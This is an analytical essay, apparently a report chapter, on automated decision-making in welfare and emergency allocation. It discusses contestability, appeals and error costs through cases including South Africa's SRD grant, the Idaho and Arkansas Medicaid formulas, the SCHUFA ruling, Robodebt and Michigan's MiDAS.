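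Designers also make judgements that look purely technical. The Swedish risk model combines four predictions into one score. It gives a weight of four to abnormal findings when the ambulance arrives, two to transport to hospital with lights and sirens, and one each to treatment by the crew and to hospital admission or death within 30 days. The researchers chose these weights so that the score would behave like the standard vital signs score. Someone who cares more about preventing deaths might choose different weights, and could argue for them long before ambulances run short.

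Suppose ten patients in a pandemic need four ventilators, and software estimates each patient's chance of survival. If a doctor must approve every allocation, a ventilator may sit unused whenever she is called away. If the software's choice takes effect unless she objects, there is no such delay, but with ten minutes to review ten patients she will probably let most choices pass. Requiring approval protects benefit claimants from a wrongful refusal, but it doesn't give patients the same protection, because they may die while waiting for approval.

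A hospital can agree in advance on a rule for allocating ventilators and leave the doctor to check the facts and look for exceptions. The people who write the rule can ask whether survival alone should decide or whether someone already on a ventilator has a stronger claim to keep it. They can also hear from disabled people who fear that the formula will give them low scores. Agreeing on the rule in advance also means that different wards apply the same one. A doctor with ten minutes can do none of this, but she can notice that a patient's record lists the wrong illness, which the people who wrote the rule could not have known.

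Aid agencies can apply the same idea to floods by agreeing on a trigger, a forecast that releases money automatically for named districts. Families can then buy food, move their animals and leave before the water arrives. Without a trigger, officials may spend the few days between forecast and flood arguing about whether the forecast is good enough.

The rule for stopping payments also works for choosing the trigger, with B as the benefit of paying early when a flood comes and H as the harm of paying when none does. Suppose early payment saves a family $120 in losses that later aid would not prevent. If no flood comes, the agency has spent $50, but the money went to a poor family that could use it, so the agency might count the harm as $30. It should pay when the probability of a flood is above 30/(30 + 120), or 20 per cent. The policy would still be sound at that threshold even if up to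 four payments in five were false alarms. If the agency has not explained this to its donors beforehand, it may lose their support after the first false alarm.

Engineers can test a trigger on old river records before anyone relies on it. If the river flooded ten times in 30 years and the trigger would have fired before seven of those floods, the agency can expect it to miss roughly three floods in ten and can keep some money for those. Testing a rule this way gives far better information about errors than watching an official approve payments one at a time during a storm.

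### When the plan does not fit

Rules made in advance work worst in cases nobody foresaw. A trigger based on river levels will not fire if an embankment breaks while the river is at a normal height, or if the flood washes away the gauge. A triage formula based on the first wave of a disease may underestimate the danger to young adults from a new strain. Somebody in a benefits office can stop and ask for advice when a case does not fit, but emergency rules are meant to speed up decisions, which leaves people little time to notice that a rule is wrong.

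Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in disaster response, describes how human control can weaken inside an organisation. Officials turn the principle of human control into procedures, and designers turn the procedures into prompts on a screen. The operator who clicks through them keeps formal responsibility but may lose the practical means to interrupt the system or to see the situation differently. If something goes wrong, people tend to blame her because she was nearest to the system. Longo also warns that when responders treat the people sensors detect as the people eligible for rescue, needs that are hard to measure drop out of the response.

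The Swedish trial included a simple protection against this. Before using the software to compare patients, dispatchers had to consider whether something outside its medical data should decide the choice. For example, a patient might be lying outdoors in the cold or already have a nurse beside him. In those cases, dispatchers chose without the software. This check takes seconds and lets them use information the model lacks.

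An aid agency could give its local officials a similar but more limited power. They could release money from a reserve when the trigger has not fired, but could not block a payment when it has. If the embankment breaks at night, an official could pay the families below it immediately and explain her reasons within a week. She might also pay her friends or a politician's supporters and claim it was an emergency. Capping the reserve and checking every such payment afterwards would limit the loss without making families wait, although less money would be left for the next district to flood.

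## Notice, reasons and appeal

An aid official can pay a family that a flood trigger missed only if she finds out about them. In a benefits office, the person who lost the money usually has to speak up. *Contestability* is the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, understand it, challenge it and have it corrected in time. For someone who depends on a benefit, it has four steps:

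- The office tells her that it has made a decision.
- It gives her reasons that are specific to her case.
- She can reach a person with the power to change the decision.
- She has money to live on until that person decides.

A claimant can fail at any of these steps, so the losses multiply. Suppose an office wrongly refuses 1,000 people. If 800 of them learn of the refusal, half of those get reasons they can use, half of those appeal and 80 per cent of the appeals succeed, the office corrects 160 of its mistakes. A tribunal that got every appeal right would raise that only to 200, while one that rejected 99 per cent of appeals would reduce it to two.

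The fourth step also affects the others, because someone who has to find food this week may not have time to collect bank statements. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) does not include this step in its list of five points at which a challenge can fail. On that list, a person may get no reason, get a reason she can't check, have evidence but nowhere to present it, face a reviewer with no clear standards, or win and see nothing corrected.

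### Explaining a model and giving reasons

An explanation of a model describes how it works. An office might truthfully tell a refused claimant that its software compares applicants' bank records with an income limit, but she couldn't do much with that. If the office instead tells her that it counted a deposit of 700 rand on 4 March as income and that the limit is 624 rand, she can reply that her brother sent the money for their mother's medicine, and show his message. She has a fact to check, the rule the office applied to it, and an idea of what evidence might change the result.

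More technical detail doesn't necessarily help. Stewart gives the example of a person who is told that her risk score was 0.73 but can't verify or respond to it. Stewart proposes a right to test a system by changing the inputs and seeing whether the result changes, without access to the model's internal workings. The claimant could remove the 700 rand deposit and see that the software would then approve her. That would show which deposit mattered, but not whether the office may lawfully count a gift as income. Fraudsters could also use such tests to learn what to hide, though Stewart suggests letting only licensed representatives run them in high-risk areas.

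Stewart also examined 168 legal disputes about algorithms. Among those that had ended, people with at least some access to evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and people without it succeeded in one of 11. Stewart warns that this difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, which weakens it as evidence for disclosure. One researcher did all the coding and counted plaintiffs as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, so stronger cases were more likely to be counted as having access.

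Sometimes every fact in a claimant's file is correct, but the decision is wrong because the rule or model is flawed. Reasons specific to her case may not reveal the flaw, so somebody has to examine the rule or model. Few claimants could do that alone, but a lawyer or statistician acting for hundreds of them can.

### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. It now pays 370 rand (about $23) a month to roughly 8 million people. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley calls it the first large-scale, fully digital grant programme of its kind in the country. According to Wits University's *Human rights implications of using algorithms for social grants* (2026), he works for the Global Center on AI Governance, which supports limits on such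 systems as a friend of the court in the litigation over the grant.

Under the rules from April 2022, people could apply only online. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks their names against the government's population, tax, student aid and unemployment insurance databases. It also asks banks how much money applicants received that month, and repeats these checks every month. Anyone with more than 624 rand is ineligible. Refused applicants have 90 days to appeal to a tribunal, also online.

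Civil society groups estimate that roughly 14 per cent of eligible people have no internet access, according to SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). That is about 2.6 million people if, as the government has estimated, 18.3 million are eligible. The state argued in court that people could borrow a smartphone from a friend, a relative or, in the countryside, their chief. But someone who borrows a phone to apply has to borrow one again to find out the result, and again to appeal.

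In *Institute for Economic Justice v Minister of Social Development*, Judge Leonard Twala (2025) described the faults in both automated checks. The bank check treated every deposit as income, even when applicants were holding the money for someone else or shared the account with relatives. The databases still listed people who had left the job or course that put them there. The state accepted that the databases were unreliable but expected applicants to get their entries updated, which Twala called absurd.

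Nobody has established how many eligible people these checks exclude. The organisations that brought the case cited a 2021 report by university researchers and a Treasury team, which suggested that 35 per cent of eligible claimants, or about 4.5 million people, were wrongly rejected because of old employment data. On appeal they put the figure for database errors at 33 per cent, according to Roberts (2026) in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. Twala did not adopt either figure as a finding.

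### Why the number of recipients fell

In April 2022 the government moved the grant from emergency law to ordinary social assistance law. At the same time it began accepting applications only online, gave the bank check priority over the databases, and cut the income limit from 595 rand to 350. It later raised the limit to 624 rand to settle a lawsuit. The last column is calculated from the numbers of applications and approvals in the judgment.

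| | Applications | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

The number of approvals almost halved in a month, but the share of applications approved did not change, so nearly all of the immediate fall came from people not applying. Some may have realised they were over the new limit, while others may not have managed the online form. The figures do not show how many people were in each group. Neither group can appeal, because people who never applied have no decision to challenge.

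A year later most of the applications had returned, but a smaller share passed, even though the income limit was higher. Less accurate checks or a different mix of applicants could explain this. Gaffley reports that the number of beneficiaries fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, but this compares the grant's early reach with its lowest month and leaves out the recovery.

### An appeal that accepted no new evidence

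The regulation on appeals barred applicants from submitting evidence or information that SASSA did not have when they applied. Applicants also could not add anything to the application form beyond the information requested. The woman whose brother sent 700 rand could therefore appeal but could not submit his message. The tribunal would again compare the deposit with the limit and reach the same result.

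The organisations told the appeal court that 99 per cent of appeals failed, and called this a "massive red flag". The rate is not evidence that the checks are accurate, because one would expect it whether nearly all the refusals were right or many were wrong for reasons the tribunal was not allowed to hear.

In the High Court, the state conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. But in August 2026 the lawyer for SASSA and the social development department still relied on appeals to defend the database checks. According to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*, he acknowledged that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said that they could appeal and have their information corrected. An appeal can correct outdated records only if the tribunal accepts new information.

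Approval did not guarantee payment either. Both sides agreed that between 10 and 15 per cent of approved applicants went unpaid each month. SASSA blamed early technical faults and people who had not supplied correct bank details or phone numbers. It gave the court a document showing that the number of unpaid applicants had dropped from over a million to hundreds of thousands a month, but the document did not show what SASSA was doing about the rest.

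### The High Court's order and the government's appeal

In January 2025 Twala declared several of the regulations unconstitutional. He ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices and allowed new evidence on appeal. He defined income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, which excludes a one-off gift. SASSA had four months to produce a plan for ending the payment delays. He rejected a challenge to two questions on the form about how applicants support themselves.

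Twala also struck down the regulations that authorise the bank and database checks. That decision is harder to defend than the rest of the order, because he agreed that a grant on this scale needs safeguards against fraud. SASSA could keep the bank check if it asked applicants about a suspicious deposit before refusing them. The check would still find undeclared salaries, and the woman with the 700 rand would have a chance to explain.

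The state's main practical objection to human intervention is the scale of the work. Its lawyer told the appeal judges that the system holds about 15 million people and that requiring human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". That may be true of checking every application by hand, but reviewing only appeals would take much less work. In March 2023 SASSA did not approve 5.7 million applications. If 5 per cent of those applicants appealed and each appeal took ten minutes to read, reading them all would take about 47,500 hours, or a month's work for roughly 300 full-time staff. The organisations' lawyer similarly said that only a minority of new applicants would need to apply in person.

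The government obtained permission to appeal in March 2025. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment. The social development department later told parliament that it could not finalise a permanent income support policy without the judgment, which was still pending, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The government has extended the existing grant until March 2028.

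The organisations started the case in July 2023, and more than three years later there is still no final ruling. They won in the High Court, helped by sworn statements from many grant recipients, which the state did not contradict. An applicant who needs 370 rand for food could hardly have brought such a case alone.

### Disability care in Idaho and Arkansas

Two American cases show what lawyers can find when they get access to a formula. Both concerned Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, which also pays for care at home. The US Constitution forbids states from taking away such benefits without due process, which includes adequate notice and a fair chance to object.

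Idaho used a formula to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, the state at first refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued on behalf of the people affected and obtained the formula and the data behind it. Jay Stanley of the ACLU reported in *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted in Idaho ACLU Case* (2017) that before building the formula, the state had thrown out about two-thirds of its records because they contained errors or made no sense.

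In 2016 the federal court held that the method produced arbitrary budgets and violated due process. It required the state to improve the formula, test it regularly, and ensure that participants who needed help with a challenge had a suitable representative. The representatives matter because some participants could not have understood even a well-written notice. Participants also could not have found the discarded records by reading their own files.

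Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person needed. That year the state replaced this with an algorithm that grouped people by their answers to a questionnaire, and some lost many hours of care a week. *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Colin Lecher, 2018) reports that errors emerged once legal aid lawyers could question officials and examine the system. The software had handled diabetes wrongly and miscoded cerebral palsy, which mostly gave people with that condition too few hours.

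In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order that stopped the department from applying the algorithm to the people who had sued. A lower court ruled against the system in 2018 because the department had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. The state could still adopt another algorithm after consulting the public. Such notice comes before any individual decision and can reveal a mistake about cerebral palsy before anyone loses care.

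### Money while an appeal is pending

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stops their payments, since they may have nothing else to live on. Medicaid recipients who appeal promptly can usually keep their services until the hearing, though the state may try to recover the cost if they lose.

Continuing payments during an appeal protects people who already receive a benefit. A new applicant has no payment to continue, and recipients of South Africa's grant are in nearly the same position every month. The state's lawyer described the grant as relief that SASSA awards month by month, so a recipient who fails one monthly check has no continuing award to preserve while she appeals.

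An office could pay everyone who appeals until the appeal is decided. If appeals take three months and 30 per cent succeed, paying 370 rand a month to 100 appellants costs 111,000 rand, of which 77,700 goes to people who lose. By the rule for stopping payments, these payments are still right if leaving an entitled person without money for three months is more than 2.3 times as bad as paying someone who isn't entitled. That seems easy to accept for a food grant. But more people might file hopeless appeals to get the three months' money, so the office would have to decide quickly or limit interim payments to people who give a specific reason.

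### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a benefit clearly has such effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented to it, or EU or national law authorises it.

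If an organisation relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express her view and contest the decision. Benefits offices mostly rely on legislation instead, which must contain "suitable measures" to protect people. How easily a claimant can reach a human therefore depends a lot on the law her parliament passed.

An office might try to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee sign whatever the software recommends. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice made this harder in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A woman who was refused a loan because of her SCHUFA score asked the agency for information about it. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that it merely supplied scores while its customers made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself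 an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no remedy, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have been required to.

By the same reasoning, a contractor's fraud score could count as the decision if caseworkers nearly always follow it. That argument would have been strong for the Polish job centres, where officials changed fewer than one profile in 100, and much weaker for Allegheny County, where screeners closed about a third of the cases labelled mandatory. The Court set no percentage, so an office that falls between the two can't be sure which rules apply.

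In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the assessment had used her data, not just a complex formula. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to what Stewart proposes. If a company claims that the details are a trade secret, it must show them to a court or data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation.

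In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. This proposal, separate from the one that delayed the AI Act's duties, would also have made clear that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. This clarification matters more to lenders than to benefits offices, which can already rely on legislation.

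### Britain's looser rules

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, let organisations make significant decisions by software alone in many more situations. They must tell the person about the decision and let her respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records, so an office can automate an ordinary housing claim more freely than a disability claim.

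LOTI's *Humans in the Lead*, an outline of legal guidance for London's councils, stresses that human review must be meaningful, not token. Councils will still have to explain the logic of automated decisions clearly, which LOTI expects could be a significant barrier to wide use of automation.

Under these rules an office may refuse a claim first and involve a person only if the claimant asks. That saves staff time on refusals nobody disputes, but it makes the claimant responsible for starting the review. A British tribunal can usually hear new evidence, so claimants are in a much better position than they were in South Africa. Still, the claimant has to understand the notice and reply to it, and she may receive no money from the claim while she does.

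### What benefit recipients think

A right to appeal might make people more comfortable with automated decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes three surveys on this in the US and the UK, with more than 3,200 participants. People chose between waiting longer, for example eight weeks, for a human administrator's decision and getting a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 per cent higher risk of wrongful rejection. About a fifth of the American sample received benefits. The British study recruited equal numbers of Universal Credit recipients and other people.

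Many participants accepted a small loss of accuracy for a shorter wait, but benefit recipients were considerably more reluctant. People who did not receive benefits overestimated how much recipients would trust AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Recipients understood non-recipients' views better than non-recipients understood theirs. An office that consults the general public about a new system may therefore get a more favourable answer than its claimants would give.

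Some British participants learned that they could appeal the AI's decision to a human administrator. This raised trust only slightly and did not change their basic view. Many said they would prefer a human caseworker even if the AI were equally fast and accurate.

The choices and the appeal were both hypothetical. Someone whose rent is due tomorrow might choose differently. Recipients who have spent weeks on the phone to a benefits office may have pictured a slow, stressful appeal, and the study does not show how they would react to one that was decided within a week while their payments continued. The small effect on trust does not make appeals less useful, since their main purpose is to correct mistakes.

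### When few people appeal

Appeals, like complaints, mostly help people who are able to make them, so an office can't conclude from a low number of appeals that its decisions are accurate.

Suppose two offices each refuse 10,000 claims. The first makes 100 mistakes and half of the people affected appeal, so it receives 50 justified appeals. The second makes 1,000 mistakes, but its letters are so confusing that only 3 per cent of the people affected appeal, so it receives 30. The second office receives fewer justified appeals despite making ten times as many mistakes.

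The share of appeals that succeed is no better as a measure. South Africa's tribunal rejected nearly everyone because it could not hear the relevant evidence, while Australian officials changed most of the aged-care classifications they ruled on, though very few people had asked for a review. An office can better estimate how often it wrongly refuses people by having staff collect the missing evidence for a random sample of unchallenged refusals. If 60 out of 400 are wrong, the error rate among unchallenged refusals is about 15 per cent, give or take 3.5 percentage points. The sample would miss people who never managed to apply. To find them, the office would need a survey or outreach in places where few people claim.

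A few capable appellants can nevertheless help thousands of others if the office treats a successful appeal as a possible sign of a wider fault. The Idaho lawsuit covered everyone whose budget came from the formula, not just the people named in it. An office can do the same without a lawsuit: if a tribunal finds that one claimant's 700 rand was a gift, the office can search its records for other refusals that depended on a single deposit and write to those people before they have to appeal.

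## Saving money and meeting need

An office has to pay staff to search its records for other people harmed by the same fault, often from the budget that also pays for help. Checks, appeals and interim payments cost money too. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) names efficiency and restraint on public spending as a key driver of automation in Australian government, which spends about a third of its money on human services. The same concern lay behind the ban on overrides in Australian aged care, which the health department defended by citing its limited budget.

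### The case for efficiency

When a budget is fixed, waste harms people in need. Suppose a food aid agency has $120,000 and feeding one person costs $100. If paperwork takes $20,000, the agency can feed 1,000 people. Software that halves the cost of paperwork lets it feed 1,100. An agency that keeps its paper files out of caution leaves those extra 100 people, who are just as hungry, without food. Wrong payments also leave less of a fixed budget for people in need.

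This argument does not depend on anyone being greedy or indifferent to the poor, because ignoring cost in effect means accepting that fewer people will be helped.

### 1,100 people instead of 1,000

Now suppose the software also wrongly cuts off 40 of the people the agency used to help. The agency still helps 1,100 in total, so 140 people gain help and 40 lose it.

The gain depends on who keeps the $10,000 that the agency saves on paperwork. If the finance ministry takes it, the agency can still help only 1,000 people. It reaches 40 new people and wrongly cuts off 40 others, so people in need gain nothing overall. The ministry may spend the money on hospitals or lower taxes, which also have value, but it has to defend that exchange openly and can't claim that the software helps more people in need.

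Even if the agency keeps the money, the 40 have a complaint that the total does not settle. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarianism ignores the separateness of persons, because it treats one person's loss and another's gain as if both belonged to a single life. For example, feeding strangers does not make a man who has lost his food less hungry. But the 140 people the old process missed are separate persons too. If they have the same right to help, the old process wronged 140 people and the software wrongs 40. That difference is a good reason to prefer the software, but the 40 can still demand that the agency find them, restore their help and make up for the loss.

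As a third option, the agency may be able to check cases before it stops anyone's help. Suppose the checks cost $3,000 and catch 30 of the 40 mistakes.

| | People helped | Newly reached | Wrongly cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old process | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Software alone | 1,100 | 140 | 40 |
| Software with checks | 1,070 | 80 | 10 |

Losing help is often worse than never having had it, because people sign leases and take on debts expecting payments to continue. Let r be how many times worse it is. Software alone scores 140 − 40r and software with checks scores 80 − 10r. Software with checks therefore scores higher than software alone if r is above 2, and higher than the old process if r is below 8. An agency that compares only the first two rows would miss the best choice for most plausible values of r.

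### A false debt under Robodebt

The savings from Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, were never meant to go to other claimants. The government adopted the scheme as a budget measure to recover benefits it believed people had received by under-reporting their wages.

The software averaged a person's yearly earnings across fortnights and compared the result with what she had declared for each one. If the average was higher, the department sent a letter asking her to confirm or correct the figures. If she did not reply, or did not prove her figures, the software treated the average as her real income and calculated a debt.

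Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 in that fortnight. (The real rules were more complicated.) A student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights and claims nothing. She then has no work for 16 fortnights and correctly receives A$8,000 in benefits. The software averages her yearly earnings of A$13,000 to A$500 a fortnight, an income that would entitle her to only A$300. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 16 fortnights, or A$3,200 in total, although she owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10 per cent penalty, raising the bill to A$3,520.

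The calculation would have worked if her employer had recorded the exact ten fortnights, or if she had earned the same amount all year. But benefits exist largely for people whose work is irregular. In 2020 the government conceded that it had falsely raised about 470,000 of some 567,000 debts, or roughly 80 per cent, according to an article from the University of Wollongong. That percentage is the share of debts that had no proper basis, not the chance that an honest person would receive one. Some people who received those 470,000 debts may have been overpaid, but averaging their income could not prove it.

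### Removing the staff checks

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, compared Robodebt with earlier practice. The comparison appears in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, a selection by the campaign group Self Employed Australia. Compliance officers used to examine the file, talk to the recipient and use legal powers to get information from employers before they decided whether a debt existed. They used income averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the average matched their real income. Robodebt applied averaging automatically whenever a recipient did not provide other information that the department accepted.

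The department aimed to handle most cases online with little or no staff involvement, and its predicted savings depended on this. Recipients had to do the work instead. Someone who had washed dishes in a café five years earlier might have to get payslips from the owner of a business that had since closed, without the department's powers to demand them. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, which approved the first compensation settlement, Murphy (2021) records that people often had substantial difficulty finding payslips and bank statements from years before.

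The remaining staff could not always correct the errors they saw. A worker at Centrelink, the benefits service, told a journalist that officers were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence people had already supplied. The minister's office rejected the claims within minutes, but the department later introduced a manual check.

According to Austaxpolicy, the government defended the scheme by saying that it neither automated debt recovery nor changed how income was assessed. This was partly true, because averaging was not new and recipients could submit evidence. But even if averaging is reasonable when a person confirms the result, it can be unreasonable when a recipient's silence counts as agreement.

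### Savings forecasts

The proposal was for 866,857 reviews that would save about A$1 billion, or roughly A$1,150 each. Other accounts give higher figures, partly because they cover more. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* puts the expected savings from the wider package at A$1.5 billion over five years, and Whiteford's *Robodebt* (2021) gives the original objective as A$1.7 billion.

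The forecast rested on a weak inference. For each earlier year, the department had already reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files and had not reviewed hundreds of thousands more. It seems to have assumed that the rest contained similar debts. The commission thought that the reviewed files had probably yielded most of the real overpayments. If officers start with the 20,000 most suspicious files and find A$3,000 in debts in each, they should not expect to find as much in each of the next 200,000.

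According to the extracts from Self Employed Australia, a pilot's results implied that 60 per cent of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. Managers still went ahead with the reviews, and measured success by the number completed and the amount saved. In their 2016 briefings to the minister, they reported unprecedented numbers of reviews but left out system faults and staff concerns.

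Two of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme concern estimates of savings from compliance checks. Departments that propose such savings should document the assumptions and data behind the estimate and give them to the finance department so that it can test them. This would help most if the finance department also asked how much of the saving depends on people failing to reply.

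### Legal warnings

In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for policy, advised that using averages to set benefits might not comply with the law. In February 2015, the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits and designed the scheme, told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the proposal would need a change in the law. He authorised further work on the proposal. In March, a Cabinet committee approved the scheme after receiving a document that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

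The Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation in 2017 was a second chance to stop the scheme. Officials withheld information and gave a false account of how it had changed since the 2014 advice, and the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal that hears benefit appeals had also rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government neither followed these decisions nor appealed them. Murphy thought it could have avoided much of the hardship by doing either. The government stopped only in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General had advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. It also conceded a test case in court.

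In 2021, Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a blunder. The royal commission, which had far more documents, found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later examined six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. Its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), found serious corrupt conduct by two officials. One had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet document, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corrupt conduct, and found too little admissible evidence to refer the two officials for prosecution.

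The royal commission's findings suggest why so many officials, beyond the two who were dishonest, continued with Robodebt. The commission described a powerful drive for savings and public servants who went to great lengths to oblige ministers, and it found little interest in whether the scheme was legal. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) also reports the finding that welfare fraud was minuscule, though ministers had given a different impression for years. An official who believes that most mismatches are fraud will see little reason to spend money checking them.

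### What Robodebt cost

Murphy put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected around A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It later refunded that money and cancelled the remaining debts. Many people said they felt branded as cheats. Some described thoughts of suicide, and the royal commission was aware of several people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them.

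The first settlement, approved in 2021, provided A$112 million, including legal costs. Payments worked like interest, based on how much the government had taken and how long it had kept the money. According to Money magazine, more than half of the recipients got less than A$300, and a quarter got less than A$50.

The lawyers reopened the case in 2024. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a second settlement with A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million for administration, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share the compensation, an average of A$3,800 each. Claimants who choose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Those who ask for an individual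 assessment should start to receive payments only in mid-2028, about 13 years after the scheme began.

The New Daily's figure of more than A$2.4 billion for the total cost to the government is misleading as a measure of loss. Carney reaches it by adding the second settlement to the refunded and cancelled debts, but the government had never collected about A$1 billion of those debts and never had a lawful claim to it. The figure also leaves out the A$971 million that Money magazine attributes to government agencies' own costs. Those costs and the two settlements add up to about A$1.6 billion, minus whatever the scheme lawfully recovered.

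Robodebt did recover some overpayments. About 202,000 of the 648,000 people in the class action got nothing from the first settlement, mostly because the department had calculated their debts from payslips, bank statements and similar evidence. A slower scheme, in which officers obtained people's actual fortnightly earnings before claiming a debt, could therefore have recovered some overpayments lawfully. It would have saved less than the forecast, which was largely unrealistic.

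### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan made a similar mistake two years earlier. In October 2013, its unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, and let it make fraud findings without human review. People who sued the state and its contractors alleged that if a worker's declared income conflicted with an employer's records, MiDAS could spread her earnings over the whole quarter, according to the federal appeals court ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). Someone who earned $6,500 in six weeks and then lost her job would appear to earn $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including the weeks when she truthfully reported no income.

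MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that asked whether she had intentionally provided false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account that people had stopped using when their benefits ended. If she did not answer within ten days, the system could find her guilty of fraud. The agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest. A supposed overpayment of $2,000 could become a bill for $10,000 before interest, which the state could collect from wages and tax refunds.

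The agency later reviewed 22,427 fully automated fraud findings and reversed 93 per cent of them. It also reviewed findings in which staff played some part, and reversed about 44 per cent. Staff therefore seem to have prevented many errors, but a process that gets nearly half of its fraud findings wrong is still indefensible. The comparison may overstate how much staff helped, because they may have handled different kinds of cases.

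Dedyaev points out that a single administrative decision started MiDAS, but reversing its effects took nine years and ended in a $20 million settlement. Meanwhile, the penalties brought the state money. An office that gains five dollars from each dollar it labels as fraud has a financial reason to prefer that label to "honest mistake", whatever its staff intend.

### What an office counts

Dedyaev argues that welfare systems drift towards control because money saved and violations found are easy to count within one budget year, while an eviction that never happened leaves no record. Once a saving is in next year's budget, managers have to find another saving before they can relax the rule that produced it. Dedyaev calls this an institutional ratchet and says reversing it usually takes a court, a legislature or a scandal.

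The theory fits Robodebt and MiDAS well, but Dedyaev tests it on only six American cases, and in one of them budget pressure didn't lead the agency to build a system that punishes people for the system's mistakes. Los Angeles County uses a model to find people at risk of homelessness and offer them help, so a false positive costs the county some money and does little harm to the person. Preliminary assessments suggest that the programme substantially reduced homelessness.

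Suppose an office stops 1,000 payments worth $1,000 each, and 300 of the stops are wrong. If 60 people appeal successfully, the office reports a saving of $940,000. That figure includes $240,000 owed to the 240 entitled people who did not appeal. The reported saving would rise if the appeal form were harder to use. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions has a related problem, since its savings estimates include claims that people closed when it began to investigate.

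An office could correct for this by investigating a random sample of stopped payments and subtracting the estimated value of wrongful refusals from its savings. It could also report the underpayments it found and the money it restored alongside overpayments. Ministers may dislike the smaller total, but it would be a more accurate measure of the savings.

### Error rates in American food aid

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income Americans buy food. States run it, while the federal government has traditionally paid the full cost of the benefits. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, passed in July 2025, makes many states pay a share of that cost from October 2027. Each state's share depends on its payment error rate, which is the value of overpayments plus underpayments divided by the value of benefits.

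| Payment error rate | State's share of benefit costs |
|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% |
| 6% to below 8% | 5% |
| 8% to below 10% | 10% |
| 10% or more | 15% |

The national payment error rate for the 2024 fiscal year was about 10.9 per cent, of which 9.3 percentage points were overpayments. The rate includes honest mistakes by families and officials, so it is not a measure of fraud.

Underpayments count toward a state's error rate, so a state can't improve its rate by giving eligible families too little. The rate excludes wrongful denials, because a family that gets nothing has no payment to check. Federal reviewers check denials and terminations separately, but the results don't affect the state's share.

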